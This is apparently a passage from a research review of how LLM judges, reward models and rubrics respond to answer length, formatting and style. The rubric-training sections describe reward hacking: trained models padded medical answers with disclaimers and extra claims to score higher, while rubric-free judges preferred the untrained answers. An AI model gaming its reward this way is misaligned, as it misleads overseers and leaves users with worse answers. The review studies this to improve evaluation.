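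The experiments also don't show that the two parts are additive. Hu and colleagues had no separate measure of desirability, so when an altered answer lost at constant entropy, they attributed the loss to desirability. The concise and detailed prompts didn't ask for changes in correctness or consistency, but the answers may still have differed in both.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that choose between two answers about a picture. In the original data, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was worse in half of the cases, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that ignored the picture and always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced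 data. The real judges did not do much better, so their preference for the more informative answer was not a reliable guide to correctness.

### Answers with filler and answers cut short

Hu and colleagues lengthened answers with new information, irrelevant details or exact copies. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested another common kind of length, elaboration that adds no new facts. The test used 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178. Because the expansion added no facts, an unbiased judge should call a tie. Soumik scored each judge as

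length preference = share of pairs where it chose the longer answer − share where it chose the shorter one

Ties count for neither side, so the measure runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no net preference.

In a second set of 25 pairs, by contrast, the longer answer was better, so a good judge should choose it. Soumik made the shorter answer in each pair by cutting off a complete answer at a sentence boundary, leaving about 40% of the text. The complete answers averaged 485 words.

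The table gives the judge's length preference on the expanded pairs under three prompts. It also gives the share of truncated pairs on which the judge chose the complete answer under the plain prompt. The plain prompt asked only for a verdict with reasons. Another prompt required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined method added a five-part rubric to that analysis, ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

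| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step | Combined | Chose complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favored the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favored the shorter one. One passage in the paper says that all the models preferred concise answers, but the paper's tables contradict this. The truncated pairs can't rule out length bias in Llama and the Gemini models, because a judge that simply preferred longer answers would also choose the complete one. They are more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, which didn't favor length on the expanded pairs but almost always chose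 the longer answer when it was more complete.

Soumik concludes that length bias varies by model family, but the evidence that Claude prefers short answers is thin. Claude's score of −0.12 over 50 pairs means it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. Chance could easily produce that gap, unless Claude called nearly all the other pairs ties. In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's supposedly expanded version was shorter than the base answer. Soumik counted whichever answer was actually longer, which is the right way to measure a preference for length, but in those pairs the longer answer was not a padded copy of the shorter one.

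The preference also changed with the prompt. Under the combined method, all five judges, including Claude, favored the longer version. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. The combined method's rubric included completeness as a criterion, which could have had this effect.

The combined method also brought Claude closest to human opinion. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, Claude's agreement with human votes rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. Llama's rose from 65.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for length also grew. A change that makes a judge agree with people more often can therefore also make it favor filler more. None of the prompts reduced length bias in all five judges.

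### Formatting had a larger effect than length

Soumik ran a similar test of formatting. Each of 50 pairs presented the same content once in plain prose and once in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The preference for Markdown, scored the same way as length, was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The preference for whichever answer came first was at most 0.04 for every judge.

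For Claude and the Gemini models, formatting mattered far more than length, while for Llama the two effects were about equal. Long answers often have more headings and lists than short ones, so a preference for formatting can look like a preference for length unless the comparison separates the two.

Headings and lists might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance, which suggests that neither format was clearly better. But there were only two of them, and one was the paper's author.

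The preference for Markdown also varied by subject. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown in every mathematics comparison (+1.00). In creative writing, Claude showed no net preference, and GPT-4o favored plain prose (−0.45). Soumik notes that judges may be responding to a real advantage in technical subjects, where lists and code blocks can help. Asking judges for step-by-step analysis reduced the overall preference for Markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same prompt slightly increased Claude's preference for length, so a change that reduces one bias may not reduce the other.

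### When the judge rates one answer at a time

Length can affect an answer's overall rating even when the judge has no second answer to compare it with. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a comparison of ratings for AI answers in global health, estimated how the odds of a higher rating changed when an answer was one standard deviation longer. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no change.

| Judge | Odds ratio |
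|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 |
| Human evaluators | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 |
| Claude | 2.57 |
| Gemini | 3.38 |

Suppose a judge rates answers of average length 4 or better half the time. For answers one standard deviation longer, a ratio of 1.20 raises that share to about 55%, and a ratio of 3.38 raises it to about 77%.

These are correlations, so the longer answers may have been better. But if they had been as much better as Gemini's ratings imply, the human evaluators should have rated them much higher too. All the judges except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content but not similarly lenient about missing information, which would tend to favor long answers.

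Claude was among the judges that most favored longer answers in this study, but it slightly favored the shorter answer under Soumik's plain prompt. The tasks and methods differed, and the model versions may have too. Knowing which company made a judge is therefore a poor way to predict whether it prefers long or short answers.

Length can also protect an answer from a low rating without raising the average much. On two of its three datasets, *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that average ratings from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 stayed fairly stable as answers got longer, but their lowest ratings rose significantly. Human ratings did not show this pattern. An analysis of averages alone could miss this effect.

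Length bias can also vary with the length of the answers. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* split students' exam answers at the median length of 277 characters. GPT-4's length bias was strongest among the longer answers and not statistically detectable among the shorter ones. Telling GPT-4 to ignore length had almost no effect. The bias halved when GPT-4 first checked which points of a sample solution appeared in the student's answer and then counted them. Under this method, a student who makes the same point twice should get credit for it only once.

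Human graders can also have length biases. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B's scores for one set of essays had a correlation of 0.47 with length, notably weaker than the correlation for human scores. The paper concludes that the model followed the rubric more closely, while people tended to confuse length with quality. On another set, ELLIPSE, the model's scores correlated with length somewhat more strongly than human scores did.

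### Cases where length earns little or nothing

Several evaluations found almost no connection between length and score. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write expert research reports, found a correlation close to zero between word count and the average score on five measures of quality across 800 reports. Most tasks also showed little association when analyzed separately.

In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, longer answers scored higher only up to a point, and the correlation between length and score within each model was at most 0.15. Answers that scored 1 were nearly empty, averaging about five to seven words, but answers that earned the top score of 7 were shorter on average than those that earned a 6.

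*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* also reports weak correlations between length and judges' scores. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory, and it did not vary length separately from content. One of these judges, GPT-4 with reference answers, sometimes gave high accuracy scores to well-structured responses that contained clinically important errors, so a judge can be unreliable even when its scores correlate only weakly with length.

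Tests that add worthless text give more direct evidence. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examined a language-model system that scores written responses to scenarios. Padding a response by rephrasing the scenario, or by naming the competency the question was meant to assess, did not raise its score. Duplicating text generally lowered the score, whereas older scoring systems that don't use language models had often given higher scores to responses with duplicated text. Off-topic responses often received the lowest possible score.

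This, and the fact that tripled answers lost in Hu and colleagues' experiments, suggests that modern judges can detect crude repetition. Fluent elaboration is harder for them to discount, and it still helped with most of the judges Soumik tested.

A detailed scoring guide might explain some of the weak correlations, because it lists what the judge should look for. But a guide doesn't always remove the link between length and score. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a larger increase in rubric score for conversations, which came from a second dataset, than for single questions. The increase was 0.68 for two-turn conversations and between 1.15 and 1.23 for conversations of four to eight turns. The longer answers may have contained more of the content that earned points under the rubric.

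### Reward models that penalize length

Some reward models now penalize length instead of favoring it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Mathematics suits a test of length bias because a solution can become much longer and still reach the same correct answer.

For each problem, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt a solution 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect attempt. They also had the model rewrite the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the original correct ones 171 and the verbose rewrites 477. The original correct solutions are called "concise" here, but they are of ordinary length, about as long as the incorrect ones.

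A reward model gives each answer a score. Fein and colleagues counted how often the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one, which would happen half the time by chance. A reward model with no length bias should do equally well with both versions of the correct solution.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
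| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

Length bias can make a model look accurate, as it did with DeBERTa. When the two solutions had similar lengths, the model could not tell which was correct. It reached 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose because it preferred the longer text. If the incorrect solution had been the verbose one, the same preference would have made it wrong most of the time.

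All four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B gave the incorrect solution a higher reward in 19% of comparisons when the correct solution was concise, and in 44% when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and the models apparently learned to penalize length. A chatbot trained with such a reward model may learn to write short answers even when a longer one would serve the user better. If the reward model were used as a judge, it would give terse models an advantage in close comparisons.

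The verbose solutions may also have been worse in ways other than length. A small model wrote them and could have introduced mistakes or confusing steps. Lower reward-model scores for those flaws would be justified, although a solution that reaches the correct answer should still usually score higher than one that doesn't.

To test how far length was responsible, Fein and colleagues removed part of the length signal from inside each reward model. They averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer, over verbose correct solutions. They subtracted the average over concise correct ones and rescaled the result to a vector p of length 1. For an answer with activations h, they then used

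h′ = h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that points in the direction of p. With this change, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%. For the four newer models, accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as expected if it had depended on length.

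These results suggest that the penalty comes from a signal linked to verbosity. They don't fully rule out a penalty for bad rewriting, because the vector p captures everything that consistently distinguishes the verbose solutions from the concise ones. If the rewriting model often added the same kind of clumsy explanation, p would include that too.

The newer reward models don't always penalize length. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of prompts, Fein and colleagues found a positive rank correlation between length and reward for all five models, from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. A model can therefore give higher rewards to long answers in general and still prefer a wrong solution to a verbose correct one. Some of the positive correlation may reflect differences between prompts. When the researchers generated 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and compared only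 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation was 0.10.

### Why checking every claim can favor short answers

A judge can reward terse answers without having any taste for brevity if it checks each claim separately. Suppose one model writes answers with 3 claims and another writes answers with 12, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that an answer contains no errors is 0.95³, or 86%, for the short answer, but only 0.95¹², or 54%, for the long one. The models are equally reliable per claim, but their scores depend on how the judge combines the results:

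| Scoring rule | 3 claims | 12 claims | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer passes only if every claim is true | 86% pass | 54% pass | Short answer |
| Share of claims that are true | 95% | 95% | Neither |
| Number of true claims | 2.85 | 11.4 | Long answer |

The share of true claims may also favor short answers in practice, because a model that has already stated what it knows best may have to add less certain claims to write more. If the last nine claims in the long answer each had an 85% chance of being true, its expected share of true claims would fall to 87.5%. A model can also raise its share by leaving out true but uncertain information that a reader would have wanted.

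Mistakes by the judge add to the penalty. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested a model judge on 500 facts, using 250 short questions and 50 long ones. The judge was right 92% of the time on short answers and 94% on long ones, so it was no worse at checking facts in long answers. But an answer with more facts gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly rejected 6% of true claims, it would reject at least one claim in 17% of entirely correct answers with 3 claims, and in 52% of those with 12.

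Automatic measures that compare an answer with a reference answer can also penalize length. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, scores from ROUGE-L and from BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, fell as answers got longer. Material that isn't in the reference tends to lower these scores even if it is true. The lower score is fair if the extra material is irrelevant, but if the material is useful, the measure penalizes the answer for being more complete than the reference.

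## How rubrics reward longer answers

A rubric can favor long answers even if the judge has no preference for length and applies every criterion correctly. The judge checks each criterion separately, and most criteria require an answer to include something, so every added sentence is another chance to meet one. Criteria that require an answer to avoid something, such as an error, could offset this, but they usually carry little of a rubric's weight.

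### What an extra sentence does to the score

In the rubric for the leftover rice question, the short answer earned 9 of the 15 available points, a score of 0.60. Suppose the model adds five sentences to it:

| Added sentence | Points | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerate cooked rice within two hours. | +3 | 0.80 |
| Cooked pasta and potatoes can carry the same bacteria. | 0 | 0.80 |
| See a doctor if you can't keep fluids down or notice blood in your stool. | +3 | 1.00 |
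| Brown rice takes longer to cook than white rice. | 0 | 1.00 |
| Salting the cooking water stops the bacteria from growing. | 0 | 1.00 |

The user asked only whether the rice was safe and hadn't eaten any, so none of these sentences does much to answer the question. Two of them match criteria and raise the score from 0.60 to 1.00, and the others don't change it. The last one is false, since ordinary amounts of salt don't stop the bacteria, but the rubric lists only one error, the claim about reheating. A judge who follows the rubric therefore can't deduct points for a mistake that the rubric's writer didn't foresee.

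A model usually can't see the rubric and has to guess what will earn points. For each sentence it might add,

expected change in score = (expected points gained − expected points lost) ÷ total positive points

Suppose a loosely related sentence has a 10% chance of meeting an unmet 3-point criterion and a 2% chance of making the 4-point error. The expected change in score is (0.30 − 0.08) ÷ 15, or about +0.015. Adding the sentence would raise the expected score as long as its chance of making that error stayed below 7.5%. With no absence-based criteria, an extra sentence could never lower the expected score. The gain shrinks as the answer meets more criteria, so extra length helps most when many are still unmet.

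### How rubrics divide their points

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues) measured the imbalance between the two kinds of criteria. A language model classified 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, and did the same for HealthBench. The table shows each type's share of the total weight.

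| What the criterion checks | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Lists or explains particular items | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Gives a safety warning or referral | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 7.8% |
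| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The small remainder fits neither group. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be misleading, bloated or slightly wrong. HealthBench is more balanced partly because its physicians wrote criteria with negative points.

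These shares are only a rough guide to how much a rubric favors length. A short answer can meet a presence-based criterion that asks for plain language, and one absence-based criterion against verbosity may discourage padding more than several that forbid particular errors.

### The Med Evidence Bench length test

On Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language medical benchmark, the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max rose by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters when the models were asked for more detail. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, which introduced the benchmark, describes several precautions that might have limited the effect of length. Physicians wrote narrow criteria, avoided giving credit twice for the same medical claim, and set the weights without regard to expected answer length. Any critical safety error reduced an answer's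 score to zero, so adding detail risked losing all credit.

The researchers randomly selected a third of the open-ended questions for the length test. Of these, 284 were standardized cases, which state the clinical question and supply the information needed to answer it. The other 122 were real laboratory reports, in which the model has to identify the problem itself.

On the standardized cases, the score rose by 0.079 per 1,000 characters for DeepSeek and 0.042 for Qwen. On the laboratory reports, the slopes were 0.052 and 0.057. None of the four 95% confidence intervals included zero.

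The criteria may explain part of this. Many required an answer to state a clinical rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation. An answer could reach the right conclusion about the patient and still lose these points. On the laboratory reports, the ten models in the main evaluation averaged 77% of the points for identifying relevant findings but only 17% for matching the findings to evidence. A detailed answer has more room to cite a guideline. The researchers consider citation a legitimate part of clinical reasoning because it lets a doctor check the advice, and on that view some of the slope reflects quality.

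The researchers then estimated how the ten models would have scored at a standard length. With b as the average slope (0.0000575 per character), they calculated for each answer

length-adjusted score = raw score − b × (length − reference length)

with a minimum of zero. The reference length was the median over all ten models, 1,151 characters for standardized cases and 1,730 for laboratory reports. Answers with a critical safety error stayed at zero. The table covers all 1,217 open-ended questions, with ranks in parentheses.

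| Model | Average length | Raw score | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,261 | 0.526 (1) | 0.531 (1) |
| OpenEvidence | 1,695 | 0.402 (2) | 0.385 (3) |
| Kimi-K3 | 1,088 | 0.397 (3) | 0.411 (2) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,277 | 0.359 (4) | 0.318 (7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 889 | 0.345 (5) | 0.371 (4) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,776 | 0.338 (6) | 0.319 (6) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,045 | 0.325 (7) | 0.341 (5) |
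| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,594 | 0.307 (8) | 0.295 (9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 1,018 | 0.288 (9) | 0.300 (8) |
| Spark X2 | 1,400 | 0.240 (10) | 0.242 (10) |

Doubao, which wrote the longest answers, fell from fourth to seventh, only 0.001 behind sixth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the shortest, moved up one place. On the laboratory reports alone, no model changed rank. On the standardized cases, Doubao and Kimi-K3 swapped second and fourth place, and two pairs of neighboring models lower in the ranking also swapped places.

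These changes come from applying two models' average slope to all ten models. If Doubao's extra text contained more useful findings than the average suggests, the adjustment lowered its score too much. The researchers therefore present the adjusted scores as a check on how sensitive the ranking is to length, and don't claim to have removed length's influence.

### Training a model on rubric scores

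A model trained on rubric scores can learn which additions tend to earn points. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on 12,519 medical prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. In the main run, the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 92% of criteria.

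The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The answers' share of the presence-based weight rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while their share of the absence-based weight fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share for specific facts, which a model can state only if it has learned them, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

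The three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging without it. The same three models made both comparisons, so the reversal doesn't come from using weaker judges in one comparison.

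The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric. The first two columns below show the average ratings on the RubricHub prompts. The last column shows the change when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, which the model had not seen in training.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
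| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The result on HealthBench was similar but milder. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the benchmark score rose from 0.212 to 0.308. Judges without the rubric still preferred the original answers, but on only 57% of the prompts where both kinds of judging produced a winner.

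The fall in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that the trained model's individual claims were less reliable, because the judges' instructions based this rating on the number of errors. One or two wrong claims earned a 5, and five or more earned a 1. A model that makes three times as many claims at the same error rate would get a lower rating. In a separate analysis, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but not a higher share of wrong claims (−0.01).

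Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that presence-based criteria caused the longer answers or the lower ratings. Training changed many things at the same time, and they ran each configuration only once. They suggest testing the explanation by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalize particular faults.

### Whether judges without a rubric are a fair comparison

The prompt encouraged some of the rubric-free judges' preferences. It made conciseness one of the qualities to rate, described a top-rated answer as "tight and focused", and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. With different instructions, the same models might have penalized the extra length less. No doctors or patients compared the two sets of answers, so the 78.4% measures what three language models preferred under this prompt, not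 how well the answers would have served a patient.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a follow-up study, shows how much such judges can disagree. It trained small Qwen3 models on rubrics in four fields, then had two judges compare the trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 93.6%. In science, the judges disagreed about which model was better, with DeepSeek preferring the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and Luna in 90.3%. Both judges usually preferred the trained model in dialogue, and almost always did in creative writing. A preference for the untrained model in medicine is therefore weak evidence about other fields.

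### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested possible causes of the problem in medicine. After training, Qwen3-4B wrote answers four times as long, and its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria assess whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for instance by stating clearly that an emergency needs urgent care. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in text.

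The study attributes this to adding up points across criteria, which lets an answer that misses the most important criterion make up the loss with easier ones. To measure the incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning raised it by about 1.

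Their alternative is to group related criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets all of them. In the rice rubric, one group could hold the advice to throw the rice away and the reason for it, worth 9 points together. Another could hold the storage advice and the symptoms, worth 6. An answer that gives everything except the advice to throw the rice away scores 10/15, or 0.67, under the ordinary sum. With groups, it gets only the second group's 6 points and scores 0.40. Extra material can still earn points if its own group is complete, but it earns nothing in a group where the answer misses another criterion.

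Training with grouped criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the model's loss on the physician criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. This suggests that the harm came less from length than from what the reward had taught the model to include and leave out. But the answers had grown to four times their original length and were still more than twice that length after the cut, so the test doesn't show the effect of returning them to their original length.

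The full method also rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a clause that cancels the requirement's points for a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physician criteria to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. The 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so the way the points add up can explain only part of the decline. A language model, not physicians, applied the criteria in all these comparisons.

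### Rubrics with a weak link to length

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer answers scored only moderately higher, probably partly because they had more useful content. The benchmark tests "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. The criteria have weights from −5 to +5, and the negative ones cover problems such as factual errors, irrelevant material and verbosity.

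For the agents from Google and OpenAI, the correlation between a report's length and its score was about 0.20 to 0.28, so length accounted for roughly 4% to 8% of the variation in scores. The correlation was lower for Perplexity's agent. Google's reports averaged about 7,500 words and scored 0.677, while Perplexity's averaged about 1,800 and scored 0.566. Sharma and colleagues argue that a report drawing on many sources needs to be long, and that each criterion is about particular content instead of a general impression. They also acknowledge that the judges could be favoring length even on individual criteria, and say that testing this would require varying length while keeping the information constant.

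*PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for image descriptions, found even weaker correlations between length and score, at −0.08 (not statistically significant) for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for Kimi-K2.6. The paper concludes that its rubrics separate wordiness from quality.

The correlations don't establish that conclusion. They show how one model's scores vary with the length of its answers when it isn't asked to write more. A complicated picture may need a longer description and also be harder to describe correctly, so the effects of length and difficulty on the score could cancel out. Med Evidence Bench tested longer answers to the same questions, which is a better way to find out whether a developer could raise a score by making a model write more. The wordier models in Lin's exam-grading study gained no advantage, but Lin didn't ask them to write more either.

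*Health-SCORE* is a stronger counterexample because its models gave shorter answers after training on rubric scores. The paper groups thousands of HealthBench criteria by meaning and condenses them into 29 general ones. For each prompt, a language model picks the relevant criteria, about eleven or twelve on average. The reward is the average over these criteria, with +1 for meeting a desirable one, −1 for meeting an undesirable one and 0 otherwise.

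After training with Health-SCORE, answers averaged 364 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 683 for the original model. Training on HealthBench's physician-written criteria also shortened them, to 425. Scores didn't drop, and on physician-written rubrics the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.345 with Health-SCORE, compared with 0.278 for a baseline that checked only whether the answer followed instructions.

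In one example, a user described a child's ear infection and asked for the information as a SOAP note, a standard format for medical records. The original model added examination findings that the user hadn't mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. The trained model wrote a much shorter note from the supplied facts and scored 0.82. But *Health-SCORE* warns that short answers can also exploit a rubric, for example by using stock phrases or emphasizing criteria that are easy to detect.

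### Why training lengthens some answers and shortens others

The balance between rewarding content and penalizing errors is one cause, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested it in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of the same model on the same prompts and changed only the reward. One reward depended on whether every sentence in the answer had support, either in a supplied document or in reliable knowledge. Another gave points for covering a rubric of required and optional information. A combined reward gave half its weight to support, 40% to the rubric and 10% to whether a judge preferred the answer to the original model's. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

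| Reward | Claims per answer | Rubric coverage | Answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.0 | 0.459 | 21.4% |
| Support only | 11.7 | 0.334 | 41.2% |
| Rubric only | 36.0 | 0.546 | 9.7% |
| Combined | 24.9 | 0.499 | 27.3% |

When rewarded only for satisfying a rubric, the model more than doubled its number of claims. When only penalized for unsupported claims, it made fewer claims and left out more of what the question called for. Everything else stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the reward caused the change. A second model, based on Llama, showed the same pattern, with its number of claims rising from 19.4 to 34.5 under the rubric reward alone and falling to 8.6 under the support penalty alone. Combining the two raised its coverage from 0.364 to 0.461 while slightly reducing its claims to 17.8, so a model can cover more of a rubric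 without making more claims.

The last column exaggerates the loss of reliability because a single unsupported claim fails an answer. If every claim had the same independent chance of being supported, a 21.4% pass rate at 16 claims per answer would imply a chance of about 91% per claim, and a 9.7% pass rate at 36 claims would imply about 94%. Real claims are neither independent nor equally difficult, but Wang and colleagues also found that support for individual claims changed much less than the pass rate.

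The Health-SCORE criteria include penalties of this kind for inventing clinical information, and one for answers that are long, redundant or verbose. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, absence-based criteria carried less than a tenth of the weight. The opposite trends in length therefore match what the experiment by Wang and colleagues would predict.

Another difference is that Health-SCORE put the chosen criteria in the model's prompt during training, so the model could aim for them directly and read the instruction to be brief. The model in the other study saw only the user's question. A model that can't see the rubric can improve its chances by covering everything the rubric might contain, which worked in the rice example.

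The tasks may have mattered too. Health-SCORE trained on health data tasks, such as turning a user's notes into a medical record. Such an answer should contain only the supplied facts, and anything extra is likely to be invented. With an open question about symptoms or treatment, there is nearly always another relevant fact to add. Health-SCORE differed in its criteria, prompts and tasks, so its results can't show how much each contributed to the shorter answers.

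## Formatting, tone and factual errors

Besides length, headings, lists, spelling, grammar and tone can also change the scores judges give, and can outweigh correctness. How easily that happens depends on the judge and on how serious the error is. In a 2023 experiment, two model judges preferred fluent answers with major factual errors to correct answers in poor English, while well-educated human judges preferred the correct ones.

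### Answers with planted flaws

In one of the first direct tests, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions. One kind was correct and well written. Two were correct but had spelling or grammatical errors. The other three had one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words, making twelve answers per question. Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

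For a question about dealing with stress, the minor errors included an invented meditation teacher and advice to sleep for ten hours. The major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. The ungrammatical answer gave sensible advice but began "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly".

GPT-4, Claude-1 and a crowd of 377 paid workers in the United States each judged 5,280 pairs, covering every combination in both orders. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji call these twenty experts, but chose them for their command of English, not their knowledge of the subjects.

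The table gives ratings on the chess scale, with 1000 as the starting point. Answers are about 100 words long unless marked as short.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
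| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

GPT-4 rated answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, which means it would prefer them about 65% of the time. Both model judges rated answers with major errors below short correct answers but above correct answers with bad grammar.

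The experts ranked answers with major errors well below correct answers that were short or ungrammatical. The crowd workers rated them all about the same. Their ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts and 97% for GPT-4. Wu and Aji conclude that crowd workers mostly didn't check facts. Some may not have read the answers closely, since their verdicts agreed with the other judges' only slightly more often than chance.

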